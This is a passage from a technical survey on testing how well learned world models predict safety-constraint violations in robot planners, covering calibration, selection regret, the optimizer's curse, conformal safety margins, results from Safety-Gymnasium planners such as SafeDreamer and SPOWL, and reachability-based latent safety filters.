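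The tester should compare predicted and true violation rates separately for each number of steps ahead. Suppose a predictor outputs a 4 per cent chance of violation for both the first and the fifteenth step of every plan, but the true rates are 1 per cent and 7 per cent. The true rate over both steps together is also 4 per cent, so the pooled result looks perfect. Yet the model overestimates the risk at the first step and badly underestimates it at the fifteenth, where errors in the learned dynamics have had time to accumulate. Wang and colleagues recommend also splitting calibration by type of hazard and predicted severity, because an average can hide severe overconfidence in rare dangerous states.

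How much a calibration error matters depends on the planner's risk threshold. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) analyses a rule that allows an action if its predicted probability of a hazard is at most a threshold τ. If τ is 10 per cent, predicting 1 per cent when the truth is 9 per cent does not change the decision. Predicting 9 per cent when the truth is 12 per cent is a much smaller error, but it allows an action that the rule should have blocked.

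### Rank agreement

A planner compares plans, so a tester also needs to know whether the model puts them in the right order. Lu and colleagues measure this with pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of pairs of plans that the model orders correctly, ignoring pairs whose true outcomes are nearly equal. For a constraint, the true cost works poorly for this measure because most plans have a cost of exactly 0 and tie. Ranking plans by their smallest true distance to a hazard breaks these ties.

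Lu and colleagues found that lower prediction error often did not improve a model's choices. Further training cut the squared error by 23 per cent for models on both Push-T and Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The Push-T model closed 57 per cent of the gap between its choices and those it would have made with the true outcomes, while the Cube model closed only 8 per cent.

According to *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), much of the error in predicted cost is common to all the candidate plans at a given state. If a model overestimates every plan's cost by the same amount, the plan with the lowest predicted cost stays the same. The common part made up most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

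Lu and colleagues shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible, and call the remaining error the decision-relevant residual. Let D be the largest remaining error. The selected plan's true cost is at most D above its adjusted predicted cost. That adjusted cost is no higher than the best plan's, which is at most D above the best plan's true cost. The selected plan's true cost is therefore at most 2D higher than the best plan's. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, reductions in a root-mean-square version of this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in selection, compared with 0.61 for reductions in squared error.

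For a constraint, however, an error common to all plans matters because the limit does not move with the predictions. Suppose the model places every circle 5 centimetres too far away. It ranks all the plans correctly by distance, so the decision-relevant residual is zero. But a plan that cuts 3 centimetres into a circle has a predicted margin of plus 2 centimetres, and the planner accepts it. A test of constraint satisfaction therefore needs calibrated margins as well as correct rankings, even if good rankings are enough for reaching a goal.

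### Selection regret

Selection regret measures how much the planner lost by relying on the model. Wang and colleagues define it as

U_ref(τ*) − U_ref(τ̂)

where U_ref is a plan's value in the reference simulator, τ̂ is the plan that the model selected, and τ* is the best plan that satisfies the constraint in the reference.

The regret formula can score an unsafe plan as better than the best safe one, as the four plans across the floor with painted circles show. If the true returns equal the predicted ones, the best safe plan goes through the gap between two circles and has a return of 9.5. The planner selected the route close round the edge, with a return of 9, so its regret is 0.5. A planner that drove straight across a circle would have a return of 10 and a regret of −0.5.

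A tester can fix this by subtracting a penalty for each violating step from U_ref. With a penalty of 1, the regret is 3.5 for the edge route and 5.5 for the straight one. With a penalty of 0.1, the regrets are 0.8 and 0.1, so driving through the circle again looks like the smaller mistake. Because the ranking depends on the penalty, the tester should publish it and report violations separately. Wang and colleagues likewise ask for false-safe and false-unsafe counts alongside the regret, plus the number of hazardous plans among the model's top choices.

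Regret also covers only the plans the search proposed. If all 50 candidates cross a circle, there is no τ* and the regret is undefined, however good the model's predictions were. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting how often this happens, and how often the search proposes a safe route the tester already knows.

### Why selected plans need their own score

In the invented example, all 100 selected plans were predicted safe, but 9 of them (9 per cent) violated the constraint. Of the other 3,900 plans predicted safe, 71 (1.8 per cent) violated it. A tester who reported only the pooled rate of 2 per cent would have understated the risk of the selected plans by a factor of more than four.

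The gap between predicted and true cost arises because the search favours plans whose costs the model underestimates. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the selected plan's expected underestimate grows roughly like σ√(2 log L), where L is the number of nearly tied plans. The formula gives 2.8σ for 50 plans and 4.1σ for 5,000.

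Constraints add a second cause. A planner that discards plans over the cost limit takes the highest-return plan among the rest, which is often a shortcut close to a hazard. There, a small error in the predicted distance can mean that a plan predicted to be safe violates the constraint.

Tian and colleagues directly measured how search affects success, again for goals and not constraints. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder, on a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. They executed the planner's current plan after every round of search on 148 problems. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan from round 30 failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

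The test has to log the search budget because the same world model would appear very different in quality when tested with 11 rounds and with 60. The effect also varies between planners. In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six it failed on at most 8 per cent, and with DINO-WM on Push-T it failed on none.

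Tian and colleagues found that predicted cost barely separated failing plans from successful ones on Wall, with an AUROC of 0.51 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent but did not change them on Cube, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

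### Finding the part that was wrong

A tester can find out whether the encoder, the learned dynamics or the cost predictor caused a false-safe prediction by replacing one part at a time with its true counterpart from the simulator and checking whether the prediction becomes correct. The table shows invented results of this test for the nine selected plans that violated the constraint.

| Part replaced | How | Violations now predicted |
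|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Render the saved scene again with every circle clearly visible, and encode that image | 2 of 9 |
| Dynamics | Execute the plan, encode the real image at every step, and apply the learned cost predictor | 7 of 9 |
| Cost | Read the robot's position from the predicted latent states with a separate network, and apply the simulator's rule | 1 of 9 |

The results add up to more than nine because the replacements overlap. Real images from later steps can show a circle that was hidden at the start, so replacing the dynamics also corrects some of what the encoder missed. The seven plans fixed by replacing the dynamics include both plans that a clear starting image fixed, which leaves five for the dynamics alone. One plan remains wrong under each single replacement, so it probably involves two errors. Errors can also cancel. If the encoder places a circle too far left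 and the dynamics drift left by the same amount, correcting either one makes the prediction worse.

Jia and colleagues replaced the world model's dynamics with the simulator's on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They scored plans by the distance between the final image and a goal image in the encoder's feature space. This cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed on the image the simulator actually reached, but only 0.54 when computed on the world model's prediction of that image. The encoder and the cost were therefore adequate on these tasks, and the errors came from the prediction.

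They also tested a fourth possible cause of failure, the search. For each failed task, they took an action sequence known to work and calculated its cost in the world model. If the known solution has a lower cost than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. This happened in 17 of 20 failures on Push-T. On Metaworld, the known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates, so a longer search would probably not have helped.

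Jia and colleagues tested this kind of diagnosis by reducing the numerical precision of the Push-T models and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The failures shifted from missed solutions to wrong scores, as they should if the method works. Failures can also originate in the training data. Tian and colleagues traced the bad plans on Wall to position labels in the released data that disagreed with the images. After training on corrected labels, the model's success rate was 82 per cent.

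### How many violations are enough?

Nine violations in 100 selected plans give an estimate of 9 per cent, but another 100 states could easily have given 6 or 12. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed share p among n independent trials, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 9 out of 100, the interval runs from about 5 to 16 per cent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down for rare events. When there are no violations, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the tester had proved that violations were impossible.

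The pooled false-safe rate needs a different kind of interval because its 4,000 plans are not independent. All the plans at one state share the same image and layout, so if the encoder missed a circle there, many of them will fail together. Treating the plans as independent gives an interval of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. If the 80 violations all came from the nine states where the selected plan also failed, an interval that accounted for this dependence would run from about 1 to more than 3 per cent. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws 100 states at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, recalculates the rate from all of their plans, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these rates is the interval. Lu and colleagues resample whole episodes and training runs in this way.

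A planner can have a substantial violation rate even if testing finds no violations. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, 300 independent runs have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing none. A clean record over 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1 per cent, a robot would violate the constraint on about 100 of 10,000 trips. The highest rate that clean runs leave possible at this confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean runs. The runs must be independent, so 300 consecutive steps of one episode do not count as 300 runs.

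### Turning measured errors into a safety margin

Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound a new error with a stated probability. A tester takes the selected plan at each of the 100 states and subtracts the true margin from the predicted one. For 95 per cent coverage, the bound is the 96th smallest of these errors. If that is 4 centimetres, the chance that the model overestimates the margin by more than 4 centimetres at a new state is at most 5 per cent, so the planner can require a predicted margin of at least 4 centimetres.

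The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new error and the 100 old ones is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, and its chance of being among the 96 smallest is 96/101, or just over 95 per cent. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the world model.

A planner can easily break this assumption because its search favours plans with large errors, so the selected plan isn't exchangeable with randomly chosen calibration candidates. Calibrating on selected plans solves this, but only until the new margin takes effect. Once the planner has to keep 4 centimetres away, it selects different plans, and some of them may pass because the model overestimates their clearance by even more. The tester should repeat the measurement on new states with the margin in effect. A different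 floor or a worn wheel can also break the assumption. Wang and colleagues describe a planner called SODA-MPC that combines conformal prediction with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent coverage is an average over all states. The margin could be large enough in every open space but fail in half of the narrow passages, if narrow passages made up less than a tenth of the states. A tester can calibrate narrow passages separately, but each group then needs enough calibration states of its own, which means at least 999 for 99.9 per cent coverage.

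## How well have learned cost predictions matched violations in Safety-Gymnasium?

Papers on planners in Safety-Gymnasium and its predecessor, Safety Gym, usually report the constraint costs the robot incurred but rarely the costs the planner predicted. Readers can see that one planner caused fewer violations than another, but not whether it predicted costs better or its robot simply moved less. Only one study, from 2026, compares a learned safety prediction with what happened next in any detail. The earlier planners are still useful because they show several ways to allow for prediction errors, and that a low incurred cost reveals little about those errors.

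### Allowing for model error

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, gave their planner neither the robot's dynamics nor the safety rule, so it had to learn both. For the dynamics they trained four neural networks for the Point robot and five for the Car, each on 80 per cent of the data. A single classifier, built from decision trees, predicted whether a state broke the rule. The predicted cost of a plan was

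Σₜ βᵗ · max_b c(sᵇₜ₊₁)

where sᵇₜ₊₁ is the state that network b predicts, c is the classifier's answer (0 or 1) and β is a discount. If any one network's rollout entered a circle, the step counted as a violation.

The search drew 500 sequences of eight steps, discarded those with a predicted violation, and refitted the distribution to the best 12 of the rest. If every sequence had a predicted violation, it kept the 12 with the lowest cost. With β at 0.4, a violation at one step outweighs all later violations combined, so these were the sequences whose first violation came latest.

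Over the first 10,000 training steps on PointGoal1, this robust planner caused 16 violations on average. A cross-entropy planner that used the same kind of learned models but subtracted a penalty for predicted violations caused 184. On PointGoal2, the robust planner caused 231 and the penalty planner 746. The two differed only in their search procedure. If 5 of the best 12 sequences are safe, the robust planner averages only those 5, while the penalty planner averages all 12, which moves its next batch towards the circle.

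Taking the worst case over several networks helps where the networks disagree, which tends to happen where data are scarce. It does not help with errors they share, and their predictions all went into the same classifier. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also made the observations easier to learn from by replacing the simulated lidar with each object's relative coordinates. The cost is easy to predict from either coordinates or lidar.

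Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a planner should raise its predicted cost to allow for model error. Their method, CAP, replaces the cost c(s, a) of taking action a in state s with

c(s, a) + γB · u(s, a)

Here γ is the discount factor, B bounds the total cost that can follow from any state, and u is an upper bound on the error in the model's prediction of the next state. If this upper bound holds everywhere, any policy that stays within the limit under the raised cost also stays within it in the true environment.

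For a small world with a finite set of states S and actions A, Ma and colleagues prove that a suitable u, with probability 1 − δ, is

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

where n is the number of times the robot has tried action a in state s. With 100 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 tries of each pair, u is about 1.1. That is more than the cost of an actual violation, even before multiplying by B. Bringing u down to 0.01 would take about 1.3 million tries of each pair. Ma and colleagues accept that a penalty of this size can leave the planner with no acceptable policy at all.

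In practice, CAP multiplies a rougher estimate of uncertainty by a factor κ and adjusts κ after each episode:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J − C))

J is the cost the robot actually incurred, C is the limit and α sets the size of the adjustment. Ground truth therefore corrects the planner during training, but only through one number per episode. The rule compares the incurred cost with the limit, not with the cost the planner predicted. A world model that misplaces one circle can produce the same correction as one that is slightly too optimistic everywhere.

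### SafeDreamer's near-zero costs

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost predictor and a constrained search to DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent whose world model learns partly by reconstructing its observations. The planning version works as follows:

1. The encoder compresses the current observation into a latent state that also carries a memory of earlier steps.
2. The planner samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps.
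3. The world model rolls each sequence forward and predicts a reward and a cost at every step. Two further networks estimate the reward and cost that come later.
4. The planner scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode: J′ = (J_H / H) · L, where J_H is the predicted cost over the horizon H and L is the episode length.
5. A sequence counts as safe if J′ is below a limit b. If there are too few safe sequences, the planner ranks all of them by lowest predicted cost. Otherwise it ranks the safe ones by predicted return, and one variant also subtracts a multiple of the predicted long-run cost.
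6. The planner refits its distribution to the best sequences, repeats this for six rounds, draws a plan from the final distribution and executes the first action.

For camera tasks, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit b to 2. If L is 1,000, a 15-step sequence counts as safe only when its predicted costs add up to less than 0.03. A single confidently predicted violation would count as about 67 when scaled to L. Huang and colleagues avoided a limit of zero because the learned cost models can return a small positive number even in a completely safe state, which would have made the planner reject every plan. They do not report the size of this false-unsafe error. Even at a limit of 2, an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step would make the planner reject every plan.

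The plan drawn in step 6 is new, so the planner has never scored it, and a tester would have to do so separately.

After 2 million training steps on five camera tasks, one version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3 per cent less cost. This figure doesn't measure the planner described above, because that version trains a policy on imagined rollouts beforehand and does no search when it acts. In a Safety-Gymnasium racing task, the same version averaged a cost of 0.43 per episode against 56 for unmodified DreamerV3, and earned a reward of 25 against 32.

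Huang and colleagues also changed what the robot observes. In the camera tasks, it has front and rear views, which give the world model more chances to detect a circle. In the tasks without cameras, they altered the state inputs to make the dynamics easier to learn, citing the 2020 planner as a precedent. They also calculated the cost in those tasks from the reconstructed observation instead of using the cost model directly, so a low cost there is evidence about predicted motion and reconstruction but not about a learned cost predictor.

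One of Huang and colleagues' baselines shows why realised cost is a poor measure of prediction accuracy. It ran a constrained cross-entropy search inside the simulator, so its predictions over 15 steps were exact, but it still struggled to stay safe in the Button task, where some obstacles move. They attribute this to the short horizon, because the baseline didn't estimate costs beyond it. A robot can satisfy the constraint for 15 steps and end up where it can no longer avoid an obstacle.

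Their ablations suggest that the world model's representation matters for safety. When they removed the reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, cost did not fall, and on PointGoal2 a larger latent state led to lower cost. They infer that better reconstruction makes cost predictions more accurate, which is plausible, but the experiments recorded realised costs and so do not show that the cost predictor improved.

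### SPOWL and the harder robots

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduced SPOWL, a planner whose world model predicts latent states without reconstructing observations. It looks only three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of later cost. It accepts plans whose predicted cost is no higher than the average for plans from a separately trained safe policy, rather than using a fixed limit. At each step, it executes the planned action only if its estimated value is at least as high as that of the policy's own action and its estimated cost is no higher. More than 60 per cent of actions came from the planner.

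Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer and TD-MPC2 on the same tasks. TD-MPC2 is the planner they built SPOWL on, and it ignores costs. The table gives reward and then constraint cost per episode after 5 million steps.

| Task | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
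| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SafeDreamer had zero cost on the legged robots Doggo and Ant, but it also earned almost no reward. Latyshev and colleagues say that it failed to learn these tasks at all. On Ant it could not begin collecting data, because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and Ant's episodes can end sooner. Its zero cost on these robots therefore doesn't show how good or bad its predictions are.

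The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SafeDreamer. Developers of a rival method ran it and gave every algorithm lidar readings, whereas SafeDreamer's own results came from cameras or altered state inputs. The difference in inputs might explain part of its cost of 10.3 on PointGoal1, where Huang and colleagues reported almost none. The cost also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 9.5.

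Adding a reconstruction loss to SPOWL did not improve safety and lowered the reward considerably. The inputs probably account for the disagreement with SafeDreamer's ablation. Lidar readings already list the hazards by type, but with a camera image the encoder has to find them, and reconstructing the image trains it to keep information about them. If so, SPOWL's success without reconstruction is weak evidence that a JEPA model would keep painted circles in its latent state when it learns from images.

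Latyshev and colleagues plot the average predicted long-run cost during training against the planner's limit, for versions with a fixed limit. The estimate starts high because the early policy is unsafe, and the robot's performance begins to improve only when the estimate falls below the limit. They also report that cost predictions covering only the next few steps were too low early in training, because the data contained few violations. The curves do not pair any prediction with its outcome. The papers on the robust planner and SafeDreamer report realised costs but not predicted ones, though the SafeDreamer paper does show predicted video frames up to 45 steps ahead.

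### A learned barrier trained on logged data

In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Samuel Younger of Imperial College London tested planners that had learned entirely from recorded data, with no practice in the simulator before the test.

The recordings came from DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) assembled in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* for algorithms that learn without further interaction with the environment. They trained several safe-learning algorithms at many cost limits, pooled the resulting trajectories, and thinned out those with nearly the same total reward and cost. DSRL holds more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks and stores costs separately from rewards. Data from both careful and reckless policies give a cost predictor many more violations to learn from than data from one good policy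 would. But the proportion of violations does not match what any particular planner will meet, so a predictor's probabilities may need recalibrating.

Younger used 2,022 trajectories from PointGoal1 and 3,442 from PointGoal2, and cut each one at its first violation. Only 329 of the PointGoal2 trajectories ran their full 1,000 steps. The world model therefore had plenty of data on approaching a hazard but none on moving inside one.

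The world model is a JEPA, but it has no camera. Its encoder reads 53 of the robot's 60 sensor values, including the lidar, and outputs a latent state of 32 numbers. A further network, g, estimates the distance from a latent state z to the nearest violation. Subtracting the safety margin ε gives the barrier, h(z) = g(z) − ε, which is positive as long as the robot keeps its margin. At every step of a plan, the planner requires

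h(zₖ₊₁) ≥ 0.95 · h(zₖ)

Suppose the margin is 20 centimetres and the robot is 60 centimetres from a circle, so h is 0.40. After the next step h must be at least 0.38, so the robot can move at most 2 centimetres closer. At 24 centimetres from the circle, it can move at most 2 millimetres closer. A plan can therefore fail the condition by approaching too fast, long before it would enter the circle, so failing it is a weaker warning than a predicted violation.

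Younger compared three main planners that used the same world model and barrier. Two were samplers, MPPI and the cross-entropy method, with 65,536 sequences per round. The third ran a small MPPI search, with 512 sequences per round, and improved the result by successive convex programming. This method replaces the learned networks with straight-line approximations near the current plan, solves the simpler problem exactly, and repeats the process up to 40 times. Because the samplers used more sequences, all three planners took about the same computing time, which was 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step for the convex planner.

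Each setting had 30 episodes, with the same 30 layouts for every planner. An episode ended at its first violation, so the violation rate is the share of episodes that contained one. This is much stricter than the usual limit of 25 violating steps per episode. It also can't be compared with SPOWL's average cost of 1.5, which could come from brief violations in most episodes or long ones in a few.

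The main comparison pooled two tasks and four margins, for a total of 240 episodes per planner. The convex planner violated the constraint in 21 per cent of episodes and each sampler in 25 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the convex planner and MPPI runs from 9.0 points fewer violations to 1.5 points more, so it is unclear which of the two is safer. The interval may be too narrow because it treats the 240 pairs as independent, although the same 30 seeds recur at each margin.

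The convex planner's lead also depends on the world model. Younger trained three versions for each task, which differed in how sharply the networks' outputs could change. The 21 per cent figure comes from the middle version. With the other two, the convex planner violated constraints slightly more often than the samplers. Over all six models, the differences were −0.1 and +0.7 points.

The choice of starting plan mattered much more. With the same world models and barrier, 58 per cent of episodes ended in a violation when successive convex programming started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one. The violation rate depends on the whole system, so a weak search can raise it even when the predictor is good.

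### When a larger margin stops helping

On PointGoal1, widening the margin from zero to 50 centimetres cut the convex planner's violation rate from 57 to 7 per cent. Each margin was tested on 30 episodes, so 7 per cent is two episodes, with a Wilson interval of about 2 to 21 per cent, but the fall is too large to be chance. Reward peaked at 1.9 with a 10-centimetre margin, but fell to 0.6 at 50 centimetres.

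The results were different in PointGoal2. The rate fell from 37 per cent with no margin to 13 per cent with margins of 10 and 20 centimetres, then rose to 43 per cent with a margin of 50 centimetres, where the average reward was negative. The samplers' results followed the same curves.

Crowding probably explains much of the rise. With a 50-centimetre margin, the Point robot must stay 70 centimetres from the centre of every hazard and 80 centimetres from every vase. If PointGoal2's 20 objects were placed at random on its 16 square metres, roughly a tenth of the floor would be far enough from all of them, compared with about 60 per cent at a 10-centimetre margin. In PointGoal1, where the vase is harmless, about a quarter of the floor would be far enough from the hazards at 50 centimetres.

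When no plan meets the barrier condition, these planners keep the robot moving. The samplers choose the sequence that breaks the condition by the smallest total amount. Younger found that at the widest margin on PointGoal2, in 26 per cent of steps the convex search chose a plan that broke the barrier, compared with none at zero margin. On PointGoal1 the share rose only from 1 to 12 per cent. A margin calculated from past errors, as in conformal prediction, can therefore be statistically sound but too wide for the planner to meet in the space available.

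### What followed a warning

To test the barrier as a monitor, Younger sorted steps by whether the chosen plan met the barrier in the world model, then checked whether a violation followed within the ten-step planning horizon. The figures cover six world models and all four margins above zero, for a total of 720 episodes per planner.

With the convex planner, violations occurred on about 4 in 10,000 steps after a plan that met the learned barrier and on about 3 in 100 steps after a plan that failed it, roughly 75 times as often. The samplers showed the same gap, so it comes from the barrier rather than from one search method. Depending on the planner, 93 to 98 per cent of violations came within ten steps of a plan that had failed the barrier. The convex planner had 12 violations without this warning in its 720 episodes.

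The lower rate can't be converted directly into a risk per episode, because the ten-step windows overlap and one violation can count at up to ten steps. Compounding a chance of 4 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps would give a 33 per cent chance of at least one violation, but this ignores the overlap. If the robot enters a circle after ten plans, of which the first seven met the barrier and the last three failed it, that one violation adds seven cases to the lower rate and three to the higher one. It also counts as a violation with a warning, even though most of the plans leading up to it looked safe.

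About two thirds of violations happened in the first 300 steps of an episode, so the risk per step was not constant. Direct counts are therefore a better guide to the risk over a whole episode. The convex planner had 12 unwarned violations, equal to 1.7 per cent of its episodes.

The two rates are also not false-safe and false-unsafe rates for plans, because the robot replanned after every action. Distinguishing a false alarm from a danger that a later plan avoided would require replaying from a saved state.

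### A good monitor without a fallback?

Younger concludes that the barrier is a reliable monitor but that the planner has no fallback when the barrier warns of danger. The study lists this among its limitations, since most violations followed plans the model had rated unsafe. On this reading, the predictions were mostly good enough, and a controller that braked at the right moments could have prevented most of the failures.

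If a violation soon followed 3 per cent of warned steps, and each warned violation accounts for one to ten of those steps, there were roughly 30 to 330 warned steps for every warned violation. A robot that braked at every warned step would stop often, though many warnings probably come in runs, so one stop might clear several. The count also includes warnings as little as one step before a violation, equally weighted with those ten steps before, so some would come too late.

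Braking is at least sensible in the Goal tasks, where the hazards don't move, but in the Button task a moving obstacle can hit a stopped robot.

The most serious limit of the evidence is that the robot can measure the distance to a violation directly. Younger calculated the barrier's training targets from the same lidar readings that the encoder receives, so for the current position the network only has to reproduce something already in its input. The learned dynamics matter for later steps, but the study does not show how much they add. A simple rule with no world model, such as a warning whenever the lidar reads less than 20 centimetres, might catch many of the same violations, but the study compares planners only with each other. Until someone tests such a rule, the 93 to 98 per cent is evidence for the barrier together with the lidar, and only weak evidence for the world model's ability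 to predict ahead.

The Point robot also has just two controls, which gives the search few ways to find plans that the model wrongly rates as safe. When the samplers' budget rose from 512 to 65,536 sequences per round, unwarned violations in 720 episodes went from 5 to 7 for one sampler and from 6 to 13 for the other. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but a rise would be expected if a longer search exploited more of the barrier's errors. Doggo, with 12 controls, would be a much harder test.

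Each combination of task and network setting had only one training run. This weakens the comparison between planners more than the result about warnings. Differences of three or four points could easily come from one lucky or unlucky run, but a 75-fold difference in risk, pooled over six models and found for every planner, probably could not.

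## What do simulators with a known safe set show about safety filters built on world models?

Younger's results do not show which of the barrier's warnings were false alarms and which marked dangers that a later plan escaped. In a small enough simulator, a computer can settle this by working out, for every state, whether the robot could still avoid a violation. The safe set consists of the states where it could. From any other state, a violation will follow whatever the robot does, even if it has not touched anything yet.

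### When is it too late to turn?

Researchers often study this problem with the Dubins car, a point that drives at constant speed and can only steer. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used one that moves at 1 metre per second, or 5 centimetres per step. At each step it goes straight or turns left or right at 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 80 centimetres. It must stay out of a round obstacle with a radius of 50 centimetres.

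The turning circle clears the obstacle only if their centres are at least 1.3 metres apart. A car heading straight for the obstacle's centre must therefore start turning at least √(1.3² − 0.8²), or about 1.02 metres, away from it. If the car gets any closer before turning, it can no longer avoid the obstacle, but the simulator keeps returning a cost of 0 for about ten more steps.

A planner with a perfect world model can still reach a state from which it cannot avoid the obstacle. Suppose it plans eight steps (40 centimetres) ahead and the goal lies behind the obstacle. At 1 metre from the obstacle's centre, driving straight has a predicted and true cost of 0 over those eight steps. The planner does not predict a violation until it is 90 centimetres from the centre, when no turn is tight enough to avoid one. A paired-candidate test would find no false-safe predictions during the approach.

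Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds the point of no return for every position and heading at once. It starts from a number ℓ(s) that is negative if state s is a violation and positive otherwise, such as the distance to the obstacle's edge. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

where f(s, a) is the state that follows when the car takes action a. V(s) is the closest the car will ever come to a violation if it always chooses the best action, and a negative value means that the car is lost.

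To solve this on a grid, the computer sets V equal to ℓ at every point, then applies the formula to all the points repeatedly until V stops changing. After n passes, V is negative wherever the car is inside the obstacle or will enter it within n steps however it steers. The car's state has only three numbers, two for position and one for heading, so a grid with 100 values of each has a million points.

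The grid solution is exact up to the grid spacing and doesn't depend on who is driving. This makes it a stricter reference than a record of collisions, because a collision doesn't show when the crash became unavoidable, and a bad driver can crash from a safe state.

While the robot runs, a safety filter checks V at the state that would result from the action a planner or human operator proposes. If the value is below a small threshold, the filter replaces that action with the one that has the highest value.

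### LatentSafe against the exact answer

Nakamura and colleagues wanted such a filter for robots with cameras and for failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. In their method, LatentSafe, a learned world model replaces f, and a classifier trained on labelled images replaces ℓ. The latent state in their car experiment has 544 numbers. Even with only two values for each, a grid would have about 10¹⁶⁴ points, so they approximated V with reinforcement learning and a slightly changed formula:

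V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state and γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes the repeated updates converge.

They used the car to measure how much accuracy they lost by using a latent state instead of the true state. They ran the same learning method twice, once with the true state and the true equations of motion and once with a world model trained on images and headings from 2,000 randomly steered drives. They then compared the sign of each learned V with the grid solution. The false-safe and false-unsafe entries in the table are percentages of all states, not of plans.

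| | Learned from true state | Learned from latent state |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and rated safe | 77.1 | 75.9 |
| Lost, but rated safe (false-safe) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Safe, but rated lost (false-unsafe) | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Lost, and rated lost | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| F₁ score (1 is perfect) | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The F₁ scores are almost equal, but LatentSafe missed only 1.4 per cent of the lost states, compared with 5 per cent for the filter trained on the true state. It also rejected more of the safe states, 2.7 per cent compared with 1 per cent. Without the grid, a tester might have used the true-state filter as the reference and marked LatentSafe wrong where it was right.

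Nakamura and colleagues also tested the fallback, which Younger's planners lacked. From 250 starts where the exact controller can avoid the obstacle, LatentSafe's safest actions avoided it 240 times and the true-state filter's avoided it 246 times. The difference of six could be chance, but the grid shows that LatentSafe's ten failures were avoidable.

In another test, the world model was trained only on straight driving and left turns, and LatentSafe classified states as unrecoverable if the car needed a right turn to escape. If a filter has fewer actions to choose from, the maximum over actions in the formula can't rise, so neither can V. Leaving an action out of the training data therefore makes a filter too cautious, provided that the rest of the model is right.

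### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A safety filter can be too permissive when its world model was trained without data on a hazard. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a certain region. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A value function learned from such rollouts rates a fatal action as harmless.

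Their method, UNISafe, trains a group of extra networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network itself expects. It then redefines a violation:

ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a scaling constant. A transition with disagreement above ε counts as a failure, like a collision. The recursion then steers the robot away from states that lead unavoidably to either one.

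Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with conformal prediction on trajectories held out from training. This limits how often the filter wrongly flags familiar transitions, but it can't bound how often the filter misses unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

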